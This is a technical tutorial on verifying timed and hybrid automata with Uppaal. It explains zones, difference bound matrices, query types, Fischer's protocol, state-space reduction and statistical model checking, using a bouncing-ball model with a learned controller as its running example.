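# Formal verification of timed and hybrid automata with Uppaal and related tools, and its use for learned controllers

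## The models, the questions they answer and the choice of tool

Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with a program, that a system meets a stated requirement in every situation its description allows, whereas testing covers only the cases someone thought to try. The proof applies to the description and doesn't show that the description matches the real machine. Timed automata and hybrid automata are two kinds of description for systems in which it matters when events happen and how physical quantities change between them. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) lists typical applications of hybrid automata as distributed processes with drifting clocks, real-time schedulers, and control protocols for manufacturing plants, vehicles and robots.

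Most of these applications have a *plant*, the physical or technical system being controlled, and a *controller*, which observes the plant and picks actions. Together, the two form a *closed loop*, in which each reacts to the other. Engineers have traditionally derived controllers by hand from the plant's equations. A *learned controller* is instead trained to choose actions. It may be a neural network, or a table that reinforcement learning has filled in by trying actions in a simulation and favouring those that led to better results. According to *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023), such controllers are close to optimal on average, but training gives no guarantee about the worst case. Penalising unsafe behaviour during training makes accidents rarer but doesn't rule them out, and it can also reduce performance.

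A *safety property* is a set of states that the system must never leave, and a run is safe if every state along it lies in that set. This is narrower than the everyday meaning of "safety". For example, "the water never rises above 2.5 m" is a safety property, but "the pump eventually starts" is not, because no finite stretch of behaviour can violate it.

### Timed automata

*A theory of timed automata* (Alur and Dill, 1994) proposed the simpler of the two models. A timed automaton is a finite state machine with a finite set of real-valued clocks, which all run at the same rate. Its nodes are called *locations* to distinguish them from states, which also include the clock values. An edge between locations may carry a *guard*, a condition on the clocks that must hold for the automaton to take the edge, and a *reset*, which sets chosen clocks to zero. For example, a model of a communication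 channel might reset a clock x when a message enters. A guard 3 ≤ x ≤ 5 on the delivery edge then allows delivery only between 3 and 5 time units after the message enters.

The guard allows the delivery but does not force it. In Uppaal, a verification tool from the universities of Uppsala and Aalborg, an *invariant* forces it. An invariant is a condition attached to a location. With the invariant x ≤ 5, the clock x cannot exceed 5 while the message is still in the channel, so the automaton has to leave that location by then.

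Beginners easily confuse invariants with safety properties. According to Uppaal's documentation of locations, states that violate an invariant do not, by definition, exist in the model. Writing the requirement "the temperature stays below 90" as an invariant therefore removes all states at 90 or above, so a later check for them will find none, even if the real system can overheat.

Real models are *networks* of several automata running in parallel. A state of the network consists of the current location of every automaton and the current value of every clock and variable. Uppaal's formal semantics has only two kinds of step. In a delay step, all clocks advance by the same amount, and the invariants must hold throughout the delay. In an action step, either one automaton takes an edge whose guard holds, or several automata synchronise over a *channel* and take their edges together. On a binary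 channel c, one automaton takes an edge marked c! and exactly one other takes an edge marked c?. On a broadcast channel, every automaton that can receive must take part, and the sender can proceed even if there are no receivers. Time cannot pass while any automaton is in an *urgent* or *committed* location. If any automaton is in a committed location, the next step must also leave a committed location.

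### Hybrid automata and the bouncing ball

A hybrid automaton can have continuous variables that are not clocks. Each location has its own law for how the variables evolve, typically a differential equation. Henzinger and colleagues call the continuous stretches *flows* and the discrete changes *jumps*. Their example is a water tank with a valve. The water level falls at some rate between 2 and 4 cm per second in one location and rises at some rate between 1 and 3 cm per second in the other. A jump switches from one location to the other.

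The running example from here on is a ball that a player has to keep bouncing. Brorholt and colleagues described it in full in 2023. The state is the ball's height p in metres and its velocity v in metres per second, positive upwards.

- In the air, $p' = v$ and $v' = -9.81$.
- At the start v is 0, and p is a random height between 7 and 10 m.
- When the ball reaches the ground, v becomes $-\beta v$, with β random and uniform between 0.85 and 0.97.
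- Every 0.1 s the player chooses to hit or not to hit. A hit has an effect only if the ball is at least 4 m up.
- If the ball is rising at speed v, a hit sends it downwards at a random speed between 0.9v + 4 and v + 4. If it is falling at 4 m/s or less, a hit brings it to exactly 4 m/s downwards. On a ball that is falling faster, a hit does nothing.
- The ball counts as dead once p ≤ 0.01 and |v| ≤ 1. The safety property is that this never happens.

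*Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) models the same system as two Uppaal components. The player is an ordinary timed automaton with a location Choose and a clock x that enforces the 0.1 s period. The ball is a hybrid automaton with a location InAir, where the differential equations apply, and a location Stop, which it enters if it hits the ground at very low speed. The safety property is then "Ball is never in Stop".

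The model is surprisingly awkward for its size. A ball that falls from height h rises after the bounce to β²h, which in the worst case is 72% of h. From 7 m, two bad bounces bring the peak down to 5.1 m and then 3.7 m, where the player can no longer reach it. Waiting to hit the ball until it peaks at exactly 4 m does not help either. The ball leaves at 4 m/s downwards, meets the ground at 9.7 m/s, and with β = 0.85 climbs back to only 3.5 m. It is then certain to die, but it bounces at least 13 more times before its speed at the ground drops to 1 m/s, so a controller that checks only for the dead state detects the mistake long after making it.

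Learning alone does not guarantee a safe strategy. In 2023, Brorholt and colleagues trained a player with a penalty of 1 per hit and 1,000 for letting the ball stop bouncing. The learned strategy is near-optimal, at about 48 hits in 120 s, but it is still not safe.

### What the class of model decides

To check a safety property, a program has to find out whether the model can reach a state outside the permitted set. This is the reachability problem, and whether a program can always solve it depends on the class of model.

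Timed automata can be checked exhaustively, even though a single clock has uncountably many values. Alur and Dill's idea is that most of the differences between those values do not matter. Guards compare clocks with constants, and changing the unit of time can make all the constants whole numbers. Uppaal requires integer bounds in its exhaustive checks, so a modeller would use a tenth of a second as the unit and write the player's 0.1 s as 1. Two sets of clock values then lead to essentially the same futures if they agree on the whole-number part of each clock, on which clocks are exactly at a whole number, and on the order of the fractional parts. The whole-number parts determine which guards hold, and the order of the fractions determines which clock will reach its next whole number first. Once a clock has passed the largest constant in any guard on it, its exact value no longer matters.

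This divides the clock values into finitely many *regions*. For two clocks x and y with largest constants 2 and 1 there are 28: six points, 14 line segments and eight open areas. In general, for a set C of clocks with largest constants $c_x$, the number of regions is at most

$$|C|! \cdot 2^{|C|} \cdot \prod_{x \in C} (2c_x + 2).$$

The bound is loose (192 for the two-clock case), but it is finite, so the infinite search becomes a search of a finite graph. However, the bound grows quickly, reaching about 10²³ for ten clocks with largest constant 10. Alur and Dill proved the problem PSPACE-complete, which means that it can be solved with memory polynomial in the size of the model, but all known algorithms may need exponential time. Practical tools use *zones*, which are larger sets of clock values described by bounds on clocks and on their differences.

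The argument depends on all clocks running at the same rate. If one of them can pause while the others run, the order of the fractional parts no longer determines what happens next. Henzinger and colleagues, who first presented their results in 1995, looked for the exact limit of decidability. Reachability is still decidable for automata like the water tank, in which each variable's rate lies in a fixed interval, if the model never compares variables with different rates and sets a variable to a fresh value whenever its rate changes. An automaton of this kind with n variables translates into a timed automaton with 2n + 1 clocks. Relaxing the second condition even slightly makes reachability undecidable. A timed automaton with one added *stopwatch*, a clock that can stop and later continue, can already simulate a two-counter machine, a primitive but fully general computer, so a program that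 solved reachability for such automata would also solve the halting problem.

The ball is well outside the decidable classes, because the rate of p is itself a changing variable, v. Undecidability means that no single procedure gives the right answer for every hybrid automaton in finite time, but it does not rule out a proof about this particular ball. Tools therefore compromise. Some compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and perhaps others. If the whole set is safe, the system is proved safe; otherwise the question stays open. Other tools help a person construct a proof. Simulation can be used on nearly any model, and it yields estimates.

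### Four readings of one Uppaal model

Kim G. Larsen of Aalborg and Paul Pettersson and Wang Yi of Uppsala created Uppaal (Uppaal, *Team*), and a group at Aalborg maintains it today. The first version dates from 1995 (Behrmann, David and colleagues, *Developing Uppaal over 15 years*). *UPPAAL in 1995* (Bengtsson, Larsen and colleagues, 1996) summarises the early tool, which handled networks of timed automata and two kinds of requirement, safety and "bounded liveness", which means that something happens within a given time. Uppaal's *Changelog* dates the addition of the statistical engine to July 2011 and of support for differential equations to February 2012. Version 5.0.0, of June 2023, merged four previously separate lines of development into one program.

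As of November 2026, Uppaal's *Academic Licenses* download page still lists 5.0.0 as the regular release, with 5.1.0-beta6 as the development snapshot. Newer research features come in separate Linux and Windows builds based on 5.1.0-beta5. The second build of Uppaal Coshy, which computes shields for hybrid systems, appeared on 5 May 2026, and TATL-1, a build for games with more than two players, appeared on 3 July 2026. Uppaal is free for academic institutions that award degrees; companies, national research agencies and private users need a commercial licence.

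Because of the merger, a single Uppaal model has four meanings, which differ in how the tool treats choices the model leaves open, such as exactly when to leave a location or which of two edges to take. *UPPAAi* (Dolog, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on connecting Uppaal to a large language model that drafts models and queries, compares the four.

The oldest kind of check is exhaustive, meaning that it covers every way of resolving every choice. The query `A[] not Ball.Stop` means "on all paths, in all states, the ball is not in Stop". The result is either a yes, which proves that the property holds in the model, or a no with a trace that leads to the violation. If the model contains stopwatches, the result may also be "maybe", because the tool then works with an over-approximation. The check includes the case where the player never hits the ball, so even a perfect exhaustive engine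 would have to reject the property. To check a particular controller this way, the modeller must build it into the model.

*Statistical model checking* replaces nondeterministic choices with random ones. The query `Pr[<=120](<> Ball.Stop)` estimates the probability that the ball stops within 120 time units, giving a confidence interval from many simulated runs. In each round, every automaton draws a random delay, and the one with the shortest delay takes one of its enabled edges. If an invariant limits the time in a location, the delay is uniformly distributed up to that limit; otherwise it is exponentially distributed, with a rate that the modeller supplies. These distributions are assumptions about the world, and if the model was written for an exhaustive check, nobody may have considered them. For example, in an exhaustive check the invariant x ≤ 5 allows the automaton to leave at any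 moment until x reaches 5, while statistical model checking also treats those moments as equally likely.

A statistical check can miss a rare error that an exhaustive check finds. In a case study by Dolog and colleagues on transmission schedules for a real-time network, a safety margin was one unit too short. This caused an error in 3 of 2,000 simulation runs, and the exhaustive engine found it in half a second. A statistical check with only a few hundred runs could easily have missed it.

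The third way to read a model is as a *timed game*, in which the controller chooses the solid edges and an adversarial environment chooses the dashed ones. For the query `control: A[] not p`, Uppaal looks for a *strategy*, a rule that gives the actions the controller may take in each state, such that p never occurs whatever the environment does. If one exists, Uppaal returns the *most permissive* one, which forbids an action only where necessary to prevent p. This engine was formerly a separate program, Uppaal Tiga, and its strategies are proved correct in the same sense as the results of an exhaustive check.

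In the fourth, which comes from Uppaal Stratego, the environment is random again and the controller learns. A query such as `strategy S = minE(cost)[<=120]: <> goal` uses reinforcement learning to look for a strategy with low expected cost. Later queries can refer to the learned strategy by adding `under S`. Adding `under Safe` to the learning query restricts learning to actions that a previously computed safe strategy allows. Without such a restriction, the learned strategy has no guarantee.

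### Where the readings come apart

Uppaal's exhaustive engine does not handle differential equations, so using one model for all four purposes can mislead, as the ball model shows. For exhaustive queries, a clock's rate may only be 0 or 1. A variable with any other dynamics must be declared as a `hybrid clock`, and according to the documentation of locations, the symbolic analysis, Uppaal's name for the exhaustive one, abstracts such variables away. The symbolic engine does not support floating-point variables, of type `double`, either. According to the documentation of data types, they are "simply ignored, which can lead to unexpected results". Both rules date from July 2014, according to the changelog, and they still hold. Dolog and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that the tool analyses differential equations by simulation and statistical model checking, and that the symbolic engines support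 only stopwatches.

If the ball's height p and velocity v are declared as hybrid clocks, an exhaustive query checks a system without either of them, so a positive answer is not evidence about the ball.

According to Uppaal's documentation of expressions, the readings can be mixed only if hybrid clocks and doubles do not influence the logic of the model, so they may not occur in guards or invariants. A variable that only adds up the energy a machine consumes meets this condition, because the machine behaves the same without it. An exhaustive verdict about the machine's timing therefore remains valid. The ball's height p does not meet the condition, because it determines both when a bounce occurs and whether a hit has any effect.

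A modeller who suspects this mistake can easily expose it by changing −9.81 to 0 and running the exhaustive query again. If the verdict stays the same, it did not depend on gravity. Checking the same property with the statistical engine also helps. If simulated runs reach a state that the exhaustive check reported as unreachable, either the model or the interpretation of it is wrong. Agreement between the two checks proves much less.

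A modeller who wants an exhaustive answer can often replace the physics with bounds on time. A ball that leaves the ground at u metres per second lands after 2u/9.81 seconds. If u always lies between 9 and 14, every undisturbed flight lasts between 1.8 and 2.9 s, and a location with a matching guard and invariant covers all of them. Uppaal can then prove properties of the order and timing of bounces. The proof is only as reliable as the bounds on u, which must be established separately.

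The statistical engine accepts the ball model unchanged, but has its own limitations. It integrates the equations numerically, so a condition such as "x equals exactly 3.14" may never come true, and the documentation of the semantics recommends a small tolerance. An edge whose guard depends on a hybrid variable, like the bounce, has to be urgent, so that the automaton takes it as soon as the guard holds. The engine also requires that only finitely many steps happen in finite time, which an idealised bouncing ball violates. Each bounce shortens the next flight by at least 3%, so the flight times add up to a finite total, within which infinitely many bounces occur. The location Stop expresses the safety property and also ends this sequence of bounces.

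### Matching method to question

The choice of tool depends mainly on the plant's dynamics and on whether the user needs a proof, a probability or a controller. For pure timing, Uppaal covers all three. If differential equations influence the behaviour, proofs require other programs, such as the reachable-set tools SpaceEx and Flow\*. RWTH Aachen provides input files for both with its standard test case *Bouncing ball*, which models the ball without a player. For systems that move in discrete steps, Brorholt and colleagues (2025) point to Tempest, a program that computes *shields* and works with the probabilistic model checker Prism. A shield is a safe strategy that leaves several actions open in each state and so can restrict or correct another controller.

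Combining rows of the table below is often useful. Someone with a learned controller for the ball might first estimate how often the controller fails, then compute a shield, retrain the controller under the shield and estimate the failure rate again.

| Dynamics | Answer needed | Method | Tool | Standing of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clocks only | Can anything go wrong? | Exhaustive check | Uppaal | Proof about the model |
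| Clocks and stopwatches | Can anything go wrong? | Exhaustive check with over-approximation | Uppaal | Proof, or "maybe" |
| Clocks only | A safe controller | Timed game | Uppaal (formerly Tiga) | Strategy with proof about the model |
| Discrete steps with probabilities | A shield | Game on a finite model | Tempest with Prism | Holds for the finite model |
| Differential equations | How likely is a failure? | Statistical model checking | Uppaal | Estimate with confidence interval |
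| Differential equations | Can anything go wrong? | Reachable sets, or deductive proof | SpaceEx, Flow\*; theorem provers | Proof if it succeeds, otherwise open |
| Differential equations | A shield | Grid of cells, with sampled simulations | Uppaal Coshy | Approximate; needs a statistical check |
| Clocks or differential equations | A cheap controller | Reinforcement learning, with or without a shield | Uppaal Stratego | Estimated cost; safety depends on the shield |
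| Differential equations with a neural network as controller | Can anything go wrong? | Reachable sets of the closed loop | Specialised reachability tools | Proof if it succeeds, otherwise open |

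## Checking a timed model in Uppaal, exhaustively and by simulation

For a model with only clocks and discrete variables, Uppaal can produce either a proof with its exhaustive engine or an estimate with its statistical engine. For safety properties, a proof is much stronger, but the exhaustive engine can run out of memory on models that the statistical engine handles easily.

### Zones as matrices

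Regions make the exhaustive search finite, but there are far too many to explore in practice. *Zone-based verification of timed automata* (Bouyer, Gastin and colleagues, 2022) explains that practical tools explore *symbolic states* instead. A symbolic state consists of a location for each automaton, a value for each discrete variable, and a zone. It represents every state that has those locations and variable values and whose clock values lie in the zone.

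The zone is the set of clock values that satisfy bounds on single clocks, such as x ≤ 2, and on differences between clocks, such as 1 ≤ y − x ≤ 2. The differences matter because they stay the same as x and y grow with time.

Uppaal stores a zone as a *difference bound matrix*. An extra clock, written 0, always has the value 0, so every bound can be written as u − v ≤ m, and the matrix holds m in row u and column v. The bound x ≤ 2 is stored as 2 in row x, column 0. The bound x ≥ 1, rewritten as 0 − x ≤ −1, is stored as −1 in row 0, column x. A missing bound is stored as ∞. An implementation must also distinguish < from ≤. Bengtsson and Yi, in *Timed Automata*, propose using the lowest bit of the machine word for this, so that two bounds can be compared in a single integer comparison.

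Different matrices can describe the same zone. For example, x ≤ 2 and y − x ≤ 2 imply y ≤ 4, so adding that bound doesn't change the zone. The tool therefore tightens each entry as far as the others allow. If the bound on u − w plus the bound on w − v is smaller than the bound on u − v, the sum replaces the bound on u − v. This is a shortest-path problem on a graph with the clocks as nodes and the entries as distances. The result is unique for each zone, which makes zones easy to compare. If the graph has a cycle with a negative total, the bounds contradict each other and the zone is empty.

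Every step of the search is then a small operation on a tightened matrix. Bouyer and colleagues give the time each one takes for n clocks:

| Operation | What happens to the matrix | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The upper bounds on single clocks (column 0) become ∞ | n |
| Guard or invariant with one bound | One entry shrinks, and the others tighten through it | n² |
| Reset of x | Row 0 and column 0 overwrite row x and column x | n |
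| Inclusion test | Compare the two matrices entry by entry | n² |
| Full tightening | Shortest paths between all pairs of clocks | n³ |

*Difference Bound Matrices* (Wimmer and Lammich, 2024) gives machine-checked proofs of these algorithms for inclusion, intersection, reset, delay and the extrapolation step described below. The proofs do not cover Uppaal's own code, most of which is not public. Uppaal's changelog for June 2003 lists a fix for a fault in the matrix library that had caused wrong answers about liveness. Users who want to check a result independently can translate many Uppaal models for TChecker, an open-source tool that Bouyer and colleagues are developing.

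### A search by hand

An example automaton has clocks x and y, both 0 at the start. It begins in location A, which has the invariant x ≤ 2. An edge with guard x ≥ 1 resets x and leads to location B, which also has the invariant x ≤ 2. From B, an edge with guard y ≥ 5 leads to an error location. Can the automaton reach the error location?

With rows and columns in the order 0, x, y, the starting point is a matrix of zeros. Delay removes the upper bounds on x and y. The invariant x ≤ 2 then puts a 2 in row x, and tightening carries it over to y, because y − x ≤ 0:

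$$
\begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0\\ 0&0&0\\ 0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}
\;\xrightarrow{\text{delay}}\;
\begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0\\ \infty&0&0\\ \infty&0&0 \end{pmatrix}
\;\xrightarrow{x\le 2}\;
\begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0\\ 2&0&0\\ 2&0&0 \end{pmatrix}
$$

This is the zone for A: x and y are equal and lie between 0 and 2. To take the edge to B, the search applies the guard x ≥ 1, which also forces y ≥ 1, and then resets x:

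$$
\begin{pmatrix} 0&-1&-1\\ 2&0&0\\ 2&0&0 \end{pmatrix}
\;\xrightarrow{x:=0}\;
\begin{pmatrix} 0&0&-1\\ 0&0&-1\\ 2&2&0 \end{pmatrix}
$$

Now x is 0 and y lies between 1 and 2. Delay in B removes the upper bounds again, and the invariant puts back x ≤ 2. Since y − x ≤ 2, tightening gives y ≤ 4:

$$
\begin{pmatrix} 0&0&-1\\ \infty&0&-1\\ \infty&2&0 \end{pmatrix}
\;\xrightarrow{x\le 2}\;
\begin{pmatrix} 0&0&-1\\ 2&0&-1\\ 4&2&0 \end{pmatrix}
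$$

The last matrix represents 0 ≤ x ≤ 2, 1 ≤ y ≤ 4 and 1 ≤ y − x ≤ 2. The guard y ≥ 5 would put −5 in row 0, column y. This entry and the 4 in row y, column 0 form a cycle with total −1, so the intersection is empty and the error location is unreachable.

With the guard y ≥ 4, the same cycle has total 0, and the intersection is the single point x = 2, y = 4. The automaton reaches this point only by staying in A for exactly 2 time units and then in B for exactly 2 more.

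The program organises such steps with two lists. *Waiting* holds symbolic states that it has found but not yet explored, and *passed* holds those it has explored. In the version that Bengtsson and Yi give, the search repeats the following until waiting is empty:

1. Take a symbolic state from waiting. If it contains a state that the query asks about, stop and report it.
2. If its zone lies inside the zone of a passed state with the same locations and variable values, drop it, since the search has already covered everything that can follow from it.
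3. Otherwise move it to passed, compute its successors along all edges, and add those with non-empty zones to waiting.

In the example, the search takes A from waiting, adds B, takes B, finds no successor and stops. It has stored two symbolic states.

For constants 2 and 5, Alur and Dill's bound gives 576 regions per location. The exact number is 92, of which the zone for A contains 5 and the zone for B contains 19. A finer unit of time adds regions but not zones. In tenths of the old unit, the constants become 20 and 50, and there are 6,284 regions per location, but still only two zones. In Bengtsson and Yi's example of a lamp with a timed switch, 8 symbolic states replace more than 50 region states. Zones do not improve the theoretical worst case, in which the search splits the clock values into pieces as small as regions, but they work well because real models rarely come close to it.

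### Making the search stop

The search above terminated, but many searches do not. Bengtsson and Yi give a small model with a location whose invariant is x ≤ 10. When x = 10, a self-loop resets x but not the clock y. An edge out of the location is enabled when y ≥ 20. After k rounds of the loop, y − x = 10k, so every round produces a new zone and the waiting list never empties.

The remedy is *extrapolation*, which drops distinctions that don't affect any guard. For each clock, the tool finds the largest constant with which the model or the query compares it, here 10 for x and 20 for y. A matrix entry above the constant of its row's clock becomes ∞. An entry below minus the constant of its column's clock becomes a strict bound at minus that constant. The zones with y − x = 0, 10 and 20 stay the same, but y − x = 30 becomes y − x > 20. The next round gives y − x > 20 again, which lies inside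 a passed zone, so the search stops after four zones.

An extrapolated zone may contain clock values that the model cannot produce. If the model's guards only compare single clocks with constants, these extra values never make an unreachable location look reachable. The search then reports no false errors, and its result is exact whether it finds a location reachable or unreachable.

The argument fails for guards on differences, such as x − y < 2. Bouyer and colleagues give an automaton with four clocks and a location it can never reach, but any extrapolation to a finite set of zones makes that location look reachable. The search may therefore report an error that doesn't exist, but it never misses a real one. According to Uppaal's changelog for September 2002, the tool marks its analysis of such models as an over-approximation if they have more than three clocks. Bengtsson and Yi describe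 a correction that splits zones along the difference constraints before extrapolating. TChecker leaves the zones unchanged and compares them in a more sophisticated way, which handles guards on differences correctly but makes the comparison NP-complete. If a modeller can express the same condition with an additional clock and a constant, that is usually simpler.

### What a query asks

An exhaustive query combines a quantifier over runs with a quantifier over the states along a run. In Uppaal's *Semantics of the Symbolic Queries* there are five forms:

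| Query | Holds if | Trace that Uppaal can show |
|---|---|---|
| `E<> p` | some run reaches a state with p | that run, if the query holds |
| `A[] p` | every reachable state satisfies p | a run to a state without p, if it fails |
| `A<> p` | every run reaches p sooner or later | a run that avoids p for ever, if it fails |
| `E[] p` | some run satisfies p all the way | that run, if the query holds |
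| `p --> q` | whenever p occurs, q follows sooner or later | a run with p and then never q, if it fails |

`A[] p` is the negation of `E<> not p`. Uppaal doesn't allow further nesting of temporal operators, so a modeller who needs a more complicated requirement has to add an automaton that observes the others and moves to an error location if the requirement is violated.

The special condition `deadlock` holds in a state from which no edge can fire, however long the system waits. Uppaal's *Syntax of Symbolic Queries* gives `A[] not deadlock` as the standard check. The automaton in the worked example fails this check when the guard is y ≥ 5, because no edge can fire once it is in B. In a real model, this would be a warning that the error is unreachable partly because the system gets stuck first.

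Uppaal evaluates conditions only between complete steps. If one process sets a variable `i` to 1 and its partner then changes `i` to another value in the same synchronised step, `A[] i != 1` can still hold.

`sup` queries return the largest value that a clock or integer expression reaches. In the worked example, `sup: y` gives 4, which shows that the error was one time unit away. Such a margin is often more useful than knowing only that a property holds. In the study of transmission schedules by Dolog and colleagues, messages had to arrive within 48 time units. One schedule had an exact worst-case latency of 46 with perfect clocks and 46 + Δ when the clocks could be off by up to Δ, for Δ up to 2. The schedule therefore still meets the deadline when Δ is 2, but with no slack.

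### Fischer's protocol

Fischer's mutual exclusion protocol is the standard exercise for these queries. Several processes want to use a resource that only one of them may use at a time. They share a single variable, `id`, which is 0 when nobody has a claim, and each process has its own clock x. In the version that comes with Uppaal the time constant is 2:

1. An idle process that sees `id` = 0 resets x and moves to the location `req`.
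2. The invariant x ≤ 2 forces it to leave `req` within 2 time units. As it leaves, it writes its own number into `id`, resets x and moves to `wait`.
3. In `wait`, once x > 2, it checks `id`. If its own number is still there, it enters the critical section `cs`. If `id` has gone back to 0, it can return to `req` and try again.
4. On leaving `cs` it sets `id` to 0.

The protocol relies entirely on timing. Suppose process P writes its number to `id` at time t. Since `id` is then no longer 0, no other process can enter `req`. Any process already in `req` must write by t + 2, and P checks `id` only after t + 2. By then all competing writes have happened, so only the last process to write finds its own number in `id`. The check must come strictly later than the last possible write, so changing > to ≥ breaks the protocol.

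For two processes, the safety property is `A[] p1.cs imply not p2.cs`. Dolog and colleagues used a language model to guide a newcomer through the protocol with six processes, and Uppaal proved mutual exclusion and the absence of deadlock. It also proved `req --> wait`, so every request eventually reaches the waiting stage. No query in the session took more than 2.1 seconds.

The query `req --> cs`, which checks that a process requesting entry to the critical section eventually gets in, failed with a four-step trace. The trace ends with the winning process in `wait`, rather than showing a process that others keep overtaking. The guard x > 2 permits the winning process to enter the critical section, but no invariant forces it to, so it can stay in `wait` forever. When a trace for a leads-to query simply stops, the cause is usually a missing invariant of this kind.

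To find real starvation, the language model had to add invariants that stopped processes from staying in `wait` or `cs` forever, and force losing processes to try again. Mutual exclusion and deadlock freedom still held, but `req --> cs` now failed. The 15-step counterexample ends in a loop that the system can repeat forever while one process never enters its critical section. Uppaal's simulator marks the steps of such a loop in red. This trace shows that Fischer's protocol guarantees mutual exclusion but not fairness, whereas the first counterexample only exposed a gap in the timed model.

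Traces are off by default. The user can switch them on in the options menu or with `-t` on the command line. A trace for a safety property is finite and ends in the bad state. One can read it backwards from there, checking which guard or missing invariant allowed each step.

Queries about what must eventually happen take more computation than safety queries. In a safety check, the search may drop a zone as soon as it lies inside a passed one. Doing this in a search for infinite runs could produce a loop that the model does not have. A simple correct method drops a zone only if it equals a passed one, but Bouyer and colleagues report that the number of zones then rises substantially. Better algorithms avoid part of this increase. Where a requirement has a deadline, it is usually better to state it as a safety property ("x never exceeds 50 while the request is pending"), which is stronger than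 "eventually" and takes less computation to check.

### What makes the search blow up

The number of symbolic states grows exponentially with the number of components. A Fischer process has four locations, so six processes have 4,096 combinations of locations, or 28,672 when combined with the seven possible values of `id`. Ten processes have about 11.5 million combinations, including the values of `id`. Many of these combinations are unreachable. In the experience of Bouyer and colleagues, extrapolation keeps the number of zones per combination small in most models, and the number of combinations is the main bottleneck.

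Clocks can still increase the number of zones the search must explore. If one process resets x and another then resets y, the result satisfies x ≥ y; in the opposite order it satisfies y ≥ x. An untimed model would reach the same state either way, but the timed search has two zones to explore. With n processes there are up to n! orders, which is 720 for six processes and 3.6 million for ten. Checkers for untimed systems avoid most of this work by exploring only one order of independent steps. Bouyer and colleagues describe attempts to do the same for timed automata, which have so far succeeded only for restricted classes of models.

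Memory usually runs out first, because the passed list has to hold everything the search has explored. The largest run in the transmission-schedule study stored 7 million states in 1.3 GB, or about 190 bytes per state. At that rate, 64 GB would hold about 350 million states, which may allow only two or three more components in the model.

#### Symmetry reduction

If several processes are interchangeable, states that differ only in which process plays which role have equivalent futures, so the search needs to explore only one of those states. Hendriks, Behrmann and colleagues built a prototype of this symmetry reduction, described in *Adding Symmetry Reduction to Uppaal*, and it entered Uppaal's development version in March 2006. The modeller identifies the processes with a *scalar set*, a type whose values can be tested for equality but have no order.

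Dolog and colleagues needed symmetry reduction to check a model of a conveyor belt that sorts black and red boxes. With five black boxes as separately named processes, the check reached its time limit. After the language model switched to scalar sets, checking a Uppaal model with five black boxes, three red ones and eight timers took 3 seconds and stored 20,160 states. With eight black boxes, the check stored 69,745 states. The search without symmetry reduction never finished, so the actual saving is unknown. For the model with five black boxes and three red ones, the theoretical maximum is a factor of 5! · 3! · 8!, or about 29 million.

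The change required more than mechanical edits, because the old model contained a function that picked the first free timer in numerical order. This makes the timers distinguishable, so the language model had to replace the function with a free choice among timers. The 2006 version of Uppaal also switched off symmetry reduction whenever the user asked for a trace. If that is a problem, the user can prove the property on the large model without traces and look for counterexamples on a smaller one.

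#### Inactive clocks

A clock is *inactive* in a location if the model will reset it before testing it again. Its current value has no effect, so the search can ignore it and treat zones that differ only in that clock as equal. Uppaal finds inactive clocks automatically. The extrapolation constants can also differ between locations. If the model compares a clock with 1,000 only during start-up, that constant need not affect the zones in normal operation.

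The modeller can also reduce the number of states by resetting discrete variables once the model stops using them. If a counter keeps its last value, Uppaal treats states that differ only in that value as distinct. Setting the counter to 0 merges them.

#### Smaller constants

The number of zones depends on the ratio between the model's constants. Expressing the same model in finer units of time does not change it, as the worked example showed. In Bengtsson and Yi's loop, which has a period of 10, the exit at y ≥ 20 led to four zones, and an exit at y ≥ 2,000 would lead to 202. This growth is a frequent problem in models that mix milliseconds with minutes.

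A smaller model of the same mechanism often makes exhaustive search feasible. In a model of cars changing lanes, which the Uppaal developers had repeatedly failed to repair, the language model cut the length of the lanes from 700 to 120 for this reason and found two bugs. A proof for lanes of length 120 doesn't cover lanes of length 700, so the group also ran the statistical engine on the full model, with more lanes and cars. Combining the two methods is sensible, though the result for the full model is an estimate.

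If all this isn't enough, Uppaal also offers *bit-state hashing*, which stores only a few bits per state. Two different states may then look the same, and the search may skip one of them. This under-approximation can find errors but cannot prove that there are none. For models with few clocks and a very large discrete part, Bouyer and colleagues recommend trying nuXmv, a checker that represents the discrete states with logical formulas instead of listing them.

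### Estimating a probability from runs

The statistical engine stores no passed list, so the size of the state space hardly affects it. Uppaal's *Semantics of the Statistical Queries* distinguishes queries that estimate a probability, test whether it exceeds a threshold, compare two probabilities, or estimate the mean of a quantity. There is also a `simulate` query, which records chosen variables along random runs. For example, `simulate[<=5;100]{x}` records x along 100 runs of 5 time units each. Looking at a few dozen of the resulting curves is probably the quickest way to notice that a model has unintended behavior.

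In the worked example, the random delays mean that the automaton leaves A at a moment drawn uniformly between x = 1 and x = 2. In the version with the guard y ≥ 4, and with another exit added to B so that runs do not get stuck, the error requires leaving A at exactly x = 2, which has probability zero. The exhaustive engine finds this error immediately, but a million simulation runs would not. The estimate of zero would be correct for the uniform distribution, but real controllers often act exactly when a timer expires. If this one does, that distribution is wrong and the error may happen every time.

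For a probability query, each run is an independent trial with a yes or no result, like a coin toss with unknown probability p. *Hoeffding's inequality* says how far the observed fraction p̂ can stray from p after n runs:

$$P(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives the number of runs that suffice for a precision of ±ε with confidence 1 − δ:

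$$n = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

| Precision ε | Runs for 95% confidence | Runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 738 | 1,060 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 26,492 |
| 0.001 | 1,844,440 | 2,649,159 |

The formula doesn't include any property of the model, so a network of a hundred automata needs no more runs than a single automaton, although each run takes longer. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% increases the number of runs by less than half, but one more decimal place of precision requires a hundred times as many.

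Hoeffding's inequality has to cover the worst case, p = 0.5, so it requires more runs than necessary when p is close to 0, as a failure probability ideally is. According to its changelog, Uppaal replaced this bound in April 2013 with the *Clopper–Pearson interval*, at least in the version that runs on a single machine. This interval is calculated directly from the binomial distribution. For k failures in n runs at 99% confidence, its upper end is the value of p at which the probability of k or fewer failures is 0.5%, and its lower end is the value at which the probability of k or more failures is 0.5%. With no failures in 738 runs, the upper end of the 95% interval is 0.5%, compared with 5% under Hoeffding's inequality.

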